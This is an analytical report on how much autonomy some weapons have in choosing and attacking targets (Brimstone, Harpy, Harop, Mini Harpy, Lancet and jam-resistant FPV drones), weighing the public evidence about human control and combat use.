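Brimstone began as an autonomous weapon and later gained a mode with closer human control, although planners often expect weapons to start under close human control and become more autonomous as technology improves. Britain issued the original requirement in 1982, with Soviet tank columns in mind. According to Think Defence, the RAF expected the Warsaw Pact to outnumber NATO so heavily that a war would end before Britain could train new crews or replace lost aircraft. Each crew therefore had to destroy several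 tanks in one pass and get home. Guiding every missile by laser would have required the aircraft, or somebody else with a laser, to stay within sight of the targets.

The government cancelled the project in 1990 and revived it after the Gulf War, still asking for a completely autonomous weapon. Brimstone won the competition in 1996. In 2000 its maker suggested a laser-guided version, but the Ministry of Defence did not adopt the idea.

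When the missile entered service in 2005, Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who had few tanks and moved among civilians. FlightGlobal reported in 2008 that Brimstone's radar and fire-and-forget guidance had challenged military planners since its introduction. Defense Media Network explains that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, and that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents have much the same radar signature.

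That can be consistent with the RAF's statement that the missile rejects buses, because it does so when its memory contains only the signatures of armoured vehicles. To attack insurgents in a pickup, it would need a profile for pickups, which civilians also drive. Even a working radar was unsuitable for this war, because it often could not distinguish a legitimate target from a civilian vehicle.

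AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009) reports that NATO tightened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in July 2009, bringing them into line with procedures the RAF had long followed.

In August 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification of Brimstone. MBDA changed the software and fitted existing missiles with a new seeker that combined laser and radar. Developing this dual-mode version cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile. An aircraft first carried the dual-mode version on an operational sortie over Iraq on 18 December 2008, but did not fire it.

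The RAF kept the radar-only option, and a crew with the new missile could select its guidance in the cockpit. In 2010 FlightGlobal reported that most British Brimstones still had the original seeker. Most of the stock could therefore attack autonomously, but the rules of engagement prevented it. This is a clear case of latent autonomy, since a change of orders could allow its use. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2017) advertises an "operator-in-the-loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement", presenting human control as useful in some wars.

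### Afghanistan and Libya

The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) states that, as of September 2011, crews in Afghanistan had fired Brimstones one at a time, using laser guidance. It does not distinguish shots guided by laser alone from those guided by laser and then radar. Sources disagree about the date of the first shot. CSIS gives June 2009, and FlightGlobal's 2010 article gives late 2009. A later FlightGlobal article puts the first combat use in 2008, perhaps because it counted a sortie on which nobody fired.

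The same government statement covers Libya, where the RAF used Brimstone from March 2011. Until mid-September, crews again fired single missiles with laser guidance. According to Think Defence, one of these missiles destroyed a tank in a narrow alley in July without damaging the surrounding buildings.

The exception came at dawn on 15 September 2011 near Sebha, in the Libyan desert, when two Tornados attacked a large group of Libyan government armoured vehicles that NATO had located. The British government says they fired about two dozen radar-guided missiles, while Think Defence says they fired 22, including twelve in one salvo. Crews had not used the salvo technique in combat before. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and CSIS notes that nobody reported collateral damage.

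The government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged other vehicles that were not burning, but several missiles may have hit the same vehicle. The published accounts do not establish which happened, so the Sebha strike provides little evidence of how well the missiles were spread across the targets. MBDA's widely repeated success rate of more than 98 per cent is for the dual-mode missile in Afghanistan and Libya, so it does not apply to the missiles fired at Sebha, which were apparently the original radar-only type.

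Marsh treats the Sebha strike as a use of Brimstone's ability to select targets autonomously. The missiles probably did decide which vehicle each would hit. But NATO had already found the vehicles, so the missiles were not searching an area in case it contained tanks.

### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

The RAF fired 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer cited by Think Defence. Public accounts of the campaign do not state which mode the missiles used. Janes (2019) describes Typhoons preparing to carry Brimstone on these missions with a laser-aiming pod, but the pod may have been for their bombs, which can also use laser guidance. Laser guidance seems likely for most of the shots because Islamic State fighters also moved among civilians, but this is an inference.

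It is even less certain which mode Ukrainian crews have used. Britain confirmed in July 2022 that it had supplied Brimstone, and videos show Ukrainian crews launching it from trucks. Britain also sent the later version, which Forces News' *Brimstone 2* calls laser-guided, but that version can also use radar alone. The Armourer's Bench suggests that one launch video may show a salvo. A salvo would suggest radar guidance, but it would not show whether the crew had already found the targets.

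In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power researcher Justin Bronk calls Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon that the war had seen up to then. He means the original version, which experts believe Britain supplied, and says it can find and kill vehicles in an area that its operators assign. That version has no laser seeker, so if Ukraine received it, its crews must have used radar guidance. They could still have aimed each missile at a tank that a drone had found, so Bronk's description of what the missile can do doesn't show how the crews used it.

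### Does choosing an area count as choosing a target?

Marsh argues that Brimstone is already an autonomous weapon. He applies the definition used by Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, which covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention". An area attack closely fits this definition. The RAF described the missile as "fully autonomous", although the RAF may have meant little more than "fire-and-forget".

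The Ministry of Defence avoided this conclusion in 2011 by defining an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's intent about as well as a human. Brimstone can't do that. Marsh objects that hardly any machine could in the foreseeable future, so the definition would exclude every weapon that people were worried about. The ministry later withdrew a similar definition.

A better defence of Brimstone is that the crew picks the place, the moment and the type of vehicle before launch, and the missile only carries out that choice. If the crew knows that a valley contains nothing but enemy tanks, it doesn't matter much which tank each missile hits, since the crew would have approved any of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) observes that armies have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without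 civilians. In such places, the crew can do much of the target selection by setting the search area carefully.

Brimstone's short flight strengthens this defence. At an assumed average speed of 400 metres a second, the missile covers 12 km in 30 seconds. A bus travelling at 50 km/h would move about 400 metres in that time, so what the crew knew at launch is still roughly true when the missile begins to search. The argument would be much weaker for a loitering munition that searches for hours.

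But the box's usefulness depends on how well the crew knows what is in it. A friendly tank may have entered it, or the crew of an enemy tank may be trying to surrender. In Ukraine both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so radar signatures may not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. Watts also defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes set target profiles within limits that people have fixed. The box is one of those limits, so under that definition it doesn't make the weapon any less autonomous.

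Under this report's definitions, an area attack is an autonomous engagement with a human out of the loop. The argument about the box is better understood as one about whether such an attack is acceptable. At Sebha, the crews had good reason to think any vehicle the missiles found would belong to the group NATO had located. If a crew drew the same box around a road junction because tanks might pass through it, the crew would choose only the place, and the missile would select the target.

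## Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy: three arrangements from one maker

Brimstone searches for only a few seconds, but the crew of a loitering munition may have to predict what an area will contain over a period of hours. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, sells three loitering munitions that give humans different roles. Harpy finds and attacks radars without a person choosing each one. Harop carries a camera, and an operator uses its video to pick the target. Mini Harpy has both a radar-detecting sensor and a camera, and IAI offers it with or without a requirement that an operator approve the attack.

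| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor for finding targets | Radar receiver | Daylight and infrared camera | Both |
| Who chooses the target | The weapon, within an area and radar types set by the crew | An operator watching the video | An operator or the weapon, depending on the option |
| Time in the air | Up to 9 hours | Up to 9 hours | 60 to 80 minutes |
| Warhead | 32 kg | 16 to 23 kg | 7 kg |

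### A Harpy mission

An air force that plans to fly through a region with enemy mobile air-defence radars can use Harpy even if it doesn't know where the radars are. According to IAI, Harpy "can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location".

The crew sets the Harpy's waiting area beforehand, as a flight route or a set of coordinates, along with the radio frequency bands of the radars it should attack (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*). According to Flight International, a launcher holds 18 Harpys and a typical battery has three launchers, so one battery could send up to 54.

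Harpy flies to the area and circles. When its receiver picks up a signal in one of the chosen bands, Harpy dives towards the source and its warhead explodes at the radar. Nobody approves the attack, and IAI's brochure *HARPY* (October 2025) lists no way to call it off. The crew is therefore out of the loop after launch.

Radars can move between Harpy's launch and its attack. In nine hours, a truck-mounted radar moving at 50 km/h could travel 450 km. A radar that was in an empty field at launch might be parked in a village when Harpy finds it. Another might enter the area from somewhere the crew never considered.

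### When the radar shuts down

A radar crew that suspects an attack can switch off its transmitter. Sources disagree about what Harpy does then. Bode and Watts write that Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling until it finds another signal. Flight International, in an article on South Korea's Harpys, reports that Harpy can attack a radar that has switched off.

Both could be right, depending on how close Harpy is to the radar. This kind of receiver measures the direction of a signal but not the distance to its source. Harpy can estimate the distance by flying across the line to the radar and measuring how much the direction shifts. If it flies *d* kilometres and the direction shifts by *θ* radians, the radar is about *d*/*θ* kilometres away. For example, a shift of 0.1 radians over 2 km puts the radar about 20 km away.

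Suppose the measured shift is wrong by one degree (an assumed figure). The true distance could be anywhere from 17 to 24 km, so Harpy could not hit a radar that went silent that far away. If the radar went silent when Harpy was 1 km away, a one-degree error in heading would move the point of impact by only about 17 metres, so Harpy might do better to carry on than to turn away. IAI has not published which it does.

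The same Flight International article mentions improved sensors that would let South Korea's next Harpys attack "non-radiating targets". This suggests that the version then in service could do so only in special cases, such as when a radar shut down late in the dive.

A radar that is switched off also cannot guide missiles at the jets overhead. Harpy may therefore help the air force without hitting anything, as long as the radar crew believes it is still circling.

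### Why a radar signal is an easy target profile

A radar cannot work without transmitting, and its signal is much stronger when it arrives at Harpy than when its echo gets back to the radar. The signal spreads out on the way to Harpy, and the small part that bounces off spreads out again on the way back. At a distance of *R* metres, the signal reaching Harpy is stronger than the returning echo by a factor of

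4π*R*² / *σ*

where *σ* is the area, in square metres, that Harpy effectively presents to the radar. At 50 km, with an assumed *σ* of 0.1, the factor is about 300 billion. The radar has a far larger antenna and can detect very faint echoes, but Harpy can manage with a small and fairly simple receiver.

Harpy's recognition task is also simple. It can check whether a measurement of a radar signal falls within a set range, whereas Brimstone has to distinguish a tank from a bus by the shape of a radar echo. Engineers could build a weapon like Harpy in the 1980s, long before software could reliably recognise vehicles in camera images. Air-defence radars also belong almost entirely to armed forces, so a correct match is usually a military object.

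But the match may be wrong. Many airport radars transmit at 2.7 to 2.9 GHz, within a wider band that military search radars also use, including the one on Aegis ships. A receiver can tell more types of radar apart if it also measures the length and spacing of the pulses. Bode and Watts mention only frequency bands, so it is unclear how finely Harpy sorts signals. Two armies that buy from the same supplier may also have identical radars, and a cheap transmitter can serve as a decoy.

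A radar beside a clinic gives off the same signal as one in the desert, so even a perfect signal match doesn't show where the radar stands or who is near it. Because Harpy has no camera, neither the weapon nor its operators can see a family living next door or a radar crew that is surrendering.

Bode and Watts argue that the larger the area and the longer the search, the harder it is for people to foresee where and when force will be used. This is a strong objection to using Harpy over towns, but a weaker one at sea or in an empty desert, where a crew can be fairly sure that anything transmitting in a military band is a legitimate target and that few civilians are nearby.

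### Does Harpy have an operator mode?

IAI's own material gives no sign that Harpy can work with a human in the loop. In its October 2025 brochure, IAI describes Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and lists "Fire and Forget" among its features. It also uses the phrase "Fully Autonomous" on the product page. When it announced a naval version of Harop, IAI described Harpy as "autonomous" and Harop as "man-in-the-loop". People often assume that Harpy can work both ways. Bode and Watts, for example, imply that it has a manual mode when they write that nobody can verify whether Harpy and Harop are operated in "autonomous or manual modes".

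The belief may go back to a project from about 2000, when FlightGlobal reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a camera and a datalink, a radio connection through which people could assign targets to it. The crew would launch a "squadron" of them, and a ground station or an aircraft would set the order in which they attacked. Setting the order would also have kept the Harpys from all diving on the same radar, as they may do when they cannot communicate.

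IAI seems to have put the camera and the link mainly in Harop. Flight International later described Harop as a bigger, improved Harpy whose operator selects targets through a satellite link, and added that IAI still offered the ordinary Harpy. Bode and Watts list a datalink among Harpy's upgrades, so some customers may have a Harpy that attacks a radar only after an operator assigns it. That would be a different version, though, not a setting that every Harpy crew can choose.

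### The Harpys sold to China

Governments can also disagree about which version a country has. Israel had sold China about 100 Harpys by 1999, according to *THE U.S. FACTOR IN ISRAEL’S MILITARY RELATIONS WITH CHINA* (Shichor, 2005). In 2004, parts of them went back to Israel for what Israel described as maintenance. American officials came to believe Israel was upgrading them, perhaps with sensors that could find radars even after they were switched off. The United States suspended work with Israel on a new fighter, and in August 2005 Israel agreed to consult Washington about such exports, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. It is also unclear which version China originally bought. FlightGlobal had reported that China was getting the version with a datalink and a camera, whereas Shichor writes that the advanced sensors came after the sale. The dispute between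 the two governments was about what Harpy could detect, not who approved its attacks, but a change in the human role would be at least as hard to see from outside.

### Harop and its operator

IAI's *HAROP* (October 2025) lists "Autonomous platform operation" and "Man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage", meaning that Harop flies itself and a person decides on the attack. IAI adds that a remote operator supervises the mission and can abort it.

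Bode and Watts quote a longer description from IAI. Before launch, a ground station programs several Harops to fly to a holding area and circle there. The operator sends one to the target area, watches its video and selects a target. The Harop then tracks the target and dives on it. If something changes, the operator can abort the attack and try again with the same weapon.

An operator has little time to abort a dive. Globes' *Armenia unveils suicide drone resembling IAI's Harop* gives a top speed of 225 knots, or about 116 metres a second, and an altitude of 15,000 feet. A vertical dive from that height at top speed would take about 40 seconds, and one from 1,000 metres about nine. If a car pulled up beside the target early in the dive, the operator could probably stop the attack. If it arrived in the last few seconds, the operator would have to notice it, decide to abort and press the control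 before the weapon was too low to pull out.

The operator has far more time before the dive. A pilot in a fast jet may get one look at a target, while a Harop operator can watch it for an hour and wait for people to leave. Supporters of loitering munitions argue that this can make them more discriminating than mortars or rockets. The argument is reasonable for Harop but does not apply to Harpy, which has no operator watching the target.

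### Can Harop attack by itself?

Several sources claim that Harop can operate autonomously. DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, states that it can operate "fully autonomously" or with a human in the loop. Airforce Technology writes that it can automatically search for, detect and attack targets, and that it has an "anti-radar homing system" as well as a camera. In 2026 the American company Palladyne AI gained the rights to make and sell Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US market. Airforce Technology's *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* reported that Harpy and Harop "operate autonomously".

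None of this is strong evidence. DIMSE cites no source for its sentence, and the Palladyne article uses one phrase to describe two very different weapons. The radar homing system would matter more, because it would let Harop attack the way Harpy does, but IAI's current brochure lists only a camera. An early or special version may have had both sensors, or the writer may have confused Harop with Harpy.

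IAI's own wording probably causes part of the confusion. Readers can easily mistake "autonomous platform operation" for a claim about attacks. The brochure also describes Harop using its camera to seek targets, "locate and identify them" and plan an attack route, but does not make clear how much of this the operator does.

IAI openly advertises full autonomy in Harpy and Mini Harpy, so unlike Samsung with its sentry gun, it has no obvious reason to hide an autonomous mode in Harop. The Harop on sale today therefore probably needs an operator to choose the target. It already tracks and dives on whatever the operator marks, so it lacks only software to choose the target itself. Whether Harop has latent autonomy depends on how close IAI or a customer is to having such software, which is not public.

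### Mini Harpy: one weapon, two descriptions

IAI announced Mini Harpy in February 2019. In *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, Lappin described the weapon as combining Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with Harop's camera and operator.

Combining a radar receiver with a camera could overcome some of Harpy's limitations. The receiver can bring the weapon close to a transmitter, and the camera can then show an operator what is around it. The camera may also keep track of a radar that stops transmitting. Bode and Watts quote IAI officials saying the weapon was meant for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

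IAI describes the human role in the Mini Harpy differently in its brochure and on its product page. The brochure, *MINI HARPY* (September 2025), advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" and lists "'Man in the Loop' to avoid collateral damage", but does not use the words "fully autonomous". The product page offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". The brochure gives an endurance of one hour, while the page gives at least 80 minutes.

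The product page is clearer than the brochure, which doesn't contradict it, since "automatic engagement" could well mean attacking without approval. But "as an option" may mean that the crew picks a mode before each flight, in which case every army that owns Mini Harpy has a weapon that can attack by itself. Or it may mean that a buyer pays for the autonomous version, and an army that bought the other one would need IAI's help to change it.

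It is also unclear which sensor the autonomous option uses. With the radar receiver, Mini Harpy would only have to do what Harpy has done for decades. With the camera, it would have to recognise "targets of all types" by their appearance, a much harder task that some attack drones in Ukraine also attempt. The brochure gives no test results for it.

### Azerbaijan, 2016 and 2020

Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and on a larger scale in the 2020 war. According to DIMSE, one reportedly hit a bus full of soldiers and killed about six of them. A bus gives off no radar signal, so either an operator or the weapon itself must have picked it out by camera, and an operator is much more likely.

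DIMSE also mentions a video, published in April 2021, of the end of a Harop's dive on an Armenian outpost. If the video came from the weapon's own camera, it must have reached the ground by radio, because the weapon destroyed itself. Somebody could have been watching until just before the impact. This fits IAI's account of how Harop works, but neither the video nor the attack on the bus proves who chose the target. Bode and Watts conclude that outsiders cannot verify which mode is in use.

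### India, May 2025

On the morning of 8 May 2025, during a short conflict with Pakistan, Indian forces attacked air-defence radars at several places in the country. PIB's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), an Indian government press statement, credits loitering munitions with "finding and destroying" targets that included radars and missile systems, but does not name the weapons or describe their modes. SSPC (2025), an Indian research institute, noted that month that officials had not confirmed which systems India used.

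Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops and was collecting the debris, according to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*. The Indian news agency ANI named the Harpy instead, Dawn noted, and so did Sentinel Assam's *Harpy drones used by Indian military to target enemy air defence systems*. Videos appeared to show pieces of Harops, but The War Zone said in *India Launched Dozens Of Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones, Pakistan Claims* that it could not verify Pakistan's claims.

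The name matters here because the model largely determines the engagement mode. After the Patriot shoot-downs, investigators had to find out how the crews had set their equipment. Harpy and Harop differ mostly in hardware, and they look different. Harpy has a delta wing, while Harop has a folding wing that spans three metres. A good photograph of the wreckage could show whether India had sent a weapon that needs an operator to choose its target.

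The evidence that India used Harop is stronger than the evidence that it used Harpy, which rests on Indian press reports. Pakistan had a reason to exaggerate how many Harops it shot down but little reason to misname them, and Globes reported in February 2026 that India had used Harop on a large scale. India owns both weapons and may have used both. If it did, operators probably chose the Harops' targets, while the Harpys attacked radars that nobody had individually chosen.

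There seems to be no confirmed later combat use of Harpy or Harop, and no confirmed combat use of Mini Harpy. Investigators would learn less from a Mini Harpy's wreckage than from a Harop's about whether an operator had approved the attack, because they would find both sensors either way. They would have to recover the software or the mission settings to find out which option the crew had used.

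## Lancet: claims of autonomy and the evidence from wreckage

Lancet is a Russian loitering munition with a camera in its nose and two X-shaped sets of wings. ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov arms group, developed it in 2019, and Russian forces have used it heavily since autumn 2022, according to Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*. As with Harop, an operator watches the video and directs the attack. Since 2023, Russian sources have claimed that Lancet can also recognise and attack targets by itself. Outsiders have tried to check this from wreckage and strike videos, but neither shows clearly whether the operator or the software chose the target.

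### How crews normally use it

A crew of two launches Lancet from a catapult, and an operator on the ground controls it by radio. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, based on sources up to December 2023, reports that ZALA advertises a range of about 40 km and a top speed of 80 to 110 km/h for the larger model, Lancet-3. The warhead weighs at most 3 kg, so a near miss may do little damage to an armoured vehicle.

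Lancet crews usually rely on a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes ZALA surveillance drones and Lancets working together to find and destroy Ukrainian howitzers. If the scout finds a howitzer 30 km from the launch site, a Lancet flying at 110 km/h needs about 16 minutes to arrive, while the scout keeps the gun in view. The operator then finds the gun in the Lancet's own video, marks it and orders the dive. A rangefinder sets off the warhead a short distance from the target, so that it works through the nets and cages that defenders put up against drones.

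The Ukrainian anti-corruption agency NACP, which keeps a database of foreign parts in Russian weapons, similarly wrote in February 2024 that Lancet tracks a target and attacks after a command from the operator (NACP, 2024). Used this way, Lancet has a human in the loop.

Lancet attacks seem to depend heavily on the ZALA scouts. Kulakova reports in *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%* that attacks fell sharply after Ukraine began using small interceptor drones to destroy the scouts. The fall would probably have been smaller if Lancets could routinely find their own targets. This evidence is only indirect, because a weapon with a small camera might need a scout to bring it close even if it could choose a target once it arrived. Scouts also film strikes, so if the figure comes from published videos, part of the fall may be due to strikes going unrecorded.

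### Who has claimed what

According to Israel Noticias, ZALA's head, Alexander Zakharov, said in a July 2023 television interview that Lancet used specific algorithms and decision-making processes, and rejected the term "artificial intelligence". Rejecting the term did not amount to denying autonomy, because a weapon can choose targets by simple rules, as Harpy does.

ZALA now calls its guidance software IRRA, a Russian abbreviation for an on-board intelligent system that acquires and recognises targets. In an undated post, *A Ukrainian Leopard tank and Caesar self-propelled howitzer were destroyed*, ZALA describes IRRA locking on to moving vehicles that its Z-16 scout drones had already found. The Russian news site www1.ru makes a bigger claim in *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (May 2026). It describes IRRA as a neural network that recognises types of target by their appearance,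 steers towards their weakest points and stays accurate under jamming. Both descriptions are compatible with an operator deciding which vehicle to attack.

The boldest claim came in October 2023, when Military Chronicles, a Russian Telegram channel, announced that Lancets were "already operating over the battlefield automatically". EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* reported the announcement and added that Lancets had identified and struck a rocket launcher on 18 October and a self-propelled gun a few days later without human intervention. The evidence for this was a faint green box and a message in the Lancets' nose-camera videos.

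Western analysts have ranged from fairly confident to sceptical about Lancet's autonomy. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in May 2023 and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Faragasso writes in his key findings that an onboard computer lets Lancet "autonomously seek and track specific objects", but later in the same study he describes software that could pick out possible targets and pass them to a ground operator, which is a more modest capability. In a February 2024 report for CNAS, Stacie Pettyjohn judged that both armies claimed to use artificial intelligence but that its use was probably limited. She called Lancet's advertised ability to identify and engage targets "unverified".

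### The computer in the wreckage

In March 2023, Ukrainian authorities displayed a shot-down Lancet that contained chips from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx, according to the Kyiv Independent. Faragasso identifies the Nvidia part as a Jetson TX2, a small computer from the same family as the one investigators found in Zaporizhzhia in 2026.

The find shows that this Lancet had enough computing power to analyse video in flight. That removes one reason to doubt the later claims, since a weapon without such a computer could hardly recognise a tank from camera images. But it does not show which firing modes the weapon had. Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions* lists several possible uses for a Jetson in such a weapon: recognising targets, helping with the final approach, keeping the weapon on course when navigation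 signals fail, or reducing the operator's workload. An engineer could install the computer for any of these and still require an operator to choose every target.

Other finds also suggest that a Jetson alone doesn't show that a drone can engage targets autonomously. Faragasso notes that the maker of the Albatross M5, a reconnaissance drone, also uses a Jetson. The Lancet displayed in March 2023 carried one about seven months before the strike videos that prompted Military Chronicles' announcement. The computer may have had another use, or little use, while ZALA worked on the software.

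In August 2026, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, wrote that an Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in another Russian weapon, the Monokhrom missile, "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026). The presence of a Jetson alone does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### A box around the target

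The strike videos from autumn 2023 are better evidence than the computer because they show some of what the software was doing. Many had a box around the target that could move with it and a message that the target was "locked", but at least three different arrangements could produce that display.

Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that video alone can't rule out the possibility that the software is only highlighting the vehicle while the operator steers.

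Alternatively, the software might track a target that the operator has marked. The operator puts a box around a truck, for example, and the computer stores the pattern of light and dark inside the box. In each new frame, it searches near the old position for the closest match, moves the box there and steers to keep the box in the centre of the picture. The software doesn't need to classify the object as a truck. This is terminal guidance towards a target that a person has chosen.

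In the third arrangement, which would be an autonomous engagement, the software compares everything in view with the vehicle classes it has learned, finds a match and attacks it without waiting for the operator. The viewer might see the same green box, because the picture does not show whether a person or the computer drew it first.

Tracking a marked target would be useful enough to explain why ZALA wanted the function. At 110 km/h, Lancet covers the last 600 metres in about 20 seconds. If jamming cut the radio link at the start of that stretch, a truck moving at 30 km/h would travel about 165 metres before Lancet arrived. Lancet would miss if it flew to the truck's last position, but might hit if it tracked the truck. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes this kind of machine vision, in which a drone memorises the image of a target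 and follows it. The institute dates its first use on Lancet-3 to mid to late 2023, and says that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets independently.

### Trouble in early 2024

In late January 2024, a video showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as one of several reported faults in the lock-on function.

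Either kind of software could have caused this mistake, so we cannot tell from it which kind the Lancet was using. A system that recognises vehicles could have misclassified the debris as one. A simple tracker could have drifted from the vehicle to the debris. As the Lancet approaches from 1 km to 100 metres, the vehicle's image becomes ten times as wide, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored pattern. Each update may include some of the background, and after enough updates the tracker can end up following something beside the vehicle.

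On 14 February the journalist David Hambling reported that the box and the "target locked" message had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that the makers had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, pointed the article out to Breaking Defense. Kott, Pettyjohn and another specialist, Samuel Bendett, thought Hambling was probably right, although Kott said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

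Hambling may well have been right, but the makers could also have removed the box from the published videos and kept the software running. Two weeks is a short period, and the people who release strike videos choose which ones the public sees. CNAS warns that the videos are not a representative sample.

Whatever happened did not last long. By 1 March, SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) described videos in which the display showed the vehicle's name instead of a lock message. The software could apparently tell a 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun from a Leopard 2 tank.

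These names are the best public evidence that Lancet recognises vehicles, because software that only tracks an object does not need to name it. An operator or a video editor could have added them, but if the software did, it must store some classes of target. Even then, the names would not show whether Lancet may attack a match by itself. Aegis also labels tracks for its crew, but in most of its settings a person must then fire. SOFX also reports that scout drones were still finding the targets and crews were directing Lancets to them.

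### What Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2026

On 16 March 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a drone over Kyiv, and HUR identified the remains as a Lancet. A week later it published a 3D model and parts list on its War&Sanctions portal, covering Lancet and Scalpel, a similar Russian weapon. HUR said an operator guides both weapons in real time. It added that the Russians were "attempting to introduce autonomous guidance elements" in Lancet, including some based on Nvidia Jetson (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones*).

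ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) translates the same phrase as "autonomous targeting". "Guidance" could mean only steering towards a target the operator has marked, while "targeting" suggests that the software might choose the target. Under either translation, the statement is evidence of an attempt, not of a working autonomous mode.

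HUR can examine wreckage that few others can. It is also a party to the war and publishes these parts lists to strengthen sanctions, so it has a reason to make Russian use of American chips sound alarming. Even so, its claim about Lancet was weaker than the one Military Chronicles had made more than two years earlier.

Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* reports HUR's finding that another Russian attack drone, the V2U, which has a Jetson Orin, can search for and select targets autonomously. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U the closest Russia has come to full autonomy. If HUR had found the same ability in Lancet, it would probably have announced that too.

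The Kyiv wreck is harder to explain because the city is well over 40 km from the front. HUR took the find as a possible sign of an upgrade. An ordinary radio link would not easily reach that far, so the Lancet may have flown part of the way without an operator. The Russians could also have used a relay or carried it there on a larger drone. Even if it did fly a long way without an operator, that would not show that it could choose a target on arrival.

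### What would settle the question

Readable software would be the most useful evidence to recover from the wreckage, and investigators recovered some from the drones in Zaporizhzhia. In a Lancet, they would need to trace what the software does after it recognises a vehicle. If it only labels the vehicle on the operator's screen, the operator still chooses whether to attack. If it can start a dive without a command, Lancet has an autonomous mode, and a stored mission setting might show whether the crew had switched it on.

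A list of target classes in the computer's memory would be weaker evidence of autonomy. It would confirm that Lancet can recognise vehicles, as the names in the videos already suggest, but Lancet could use the list either to assist an operator or to attack automatically.

A strike could also prove that a Lancet chose its own target, but only if the radio link was shown to have failed before anyone marked the target. The clearest case would be a hit on a vehicle that drove into the area after the link failed. Lancet's own videos are unlikely to provide this evidence because they reach the ground by radio, so the video link must have been working, although the separate command link might have been jammed. Ukrainian jamming logs, matched with footage from another drone, would be more convincing.

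No public source offers evidence of this kind for Lancet. The record supports calling it an operator-guided weapon that can probably track a marked target and perhaps recognise some vehicle types, but does not establish that it has an autonomous engagement mode. Lancet may still be close to having such a mode. If IRRA already recognises vehicles and steers to them, as www1.ru describes, ZALA might need only to let it attack a recognised vehicle without an operator's command. It is unclear whether Lancet would then hit the right vehicle reliably enough to be worth using, given that the one that hit the debris pile had started with the right vehicle.

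## Attack drones that continue without a radio link

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Many of these are cheap FPV ("first-person view") drones, which an operator flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. One remedy is to connect the drone to its operator with a trailing fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. Another is to let software on the drone finish the attack.

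News reports often use "AI drone" for two different functions. With target lock, an operator finds and marks a target, and the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. With class search, an operator sends the drone to an area, where the software attacks something that matches a class of object it has learned to recognise. Public evidence supports the claim that Lancet has target lock but doesn't establish that it has class search.

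### Target lock and class search

Suppose an operator sees soldiers unloading ammunition from a truck on the video from an FPV drone. The operator marks the truck and starts the attack. A jammer then cuts the link, but the drone tracks the truck and hits it. A human was in the loop because a person chose that truck and approved the attack, even though nobody could have called it off in the last few seconds.

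With class search, the operator might instead enter a stretch of road and the class "truck" before launch. The drone flies there, its software compares the camera's picture with the class, and the drone dives on a match. This is an autonomous engagement because nobody has looked at that particular truck, which could be carrying ammunition, wounded soldiers or civilian goods.

| Step | Target lock | Class search |
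|---|---|---|
| Search and detect | Operator, using live video | Software, within an area the operator has set |
| Identify | Operator, sometimes with possible targets highlighted on screen | Software, by comparison with trained classes |
| Select | Operator marks one object | Software picks one of the matches |
| Start the attack | Operator | Software |
| Track and steer to impact | Software | Software |

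As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that searches for a class of target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that does not. The tracking and steering software can also be the same. Class search adds software that recognises the classes, a rule for choosing between several matches, and permission to attack without a command. A drone with no link at all must also find its own way to the search area.

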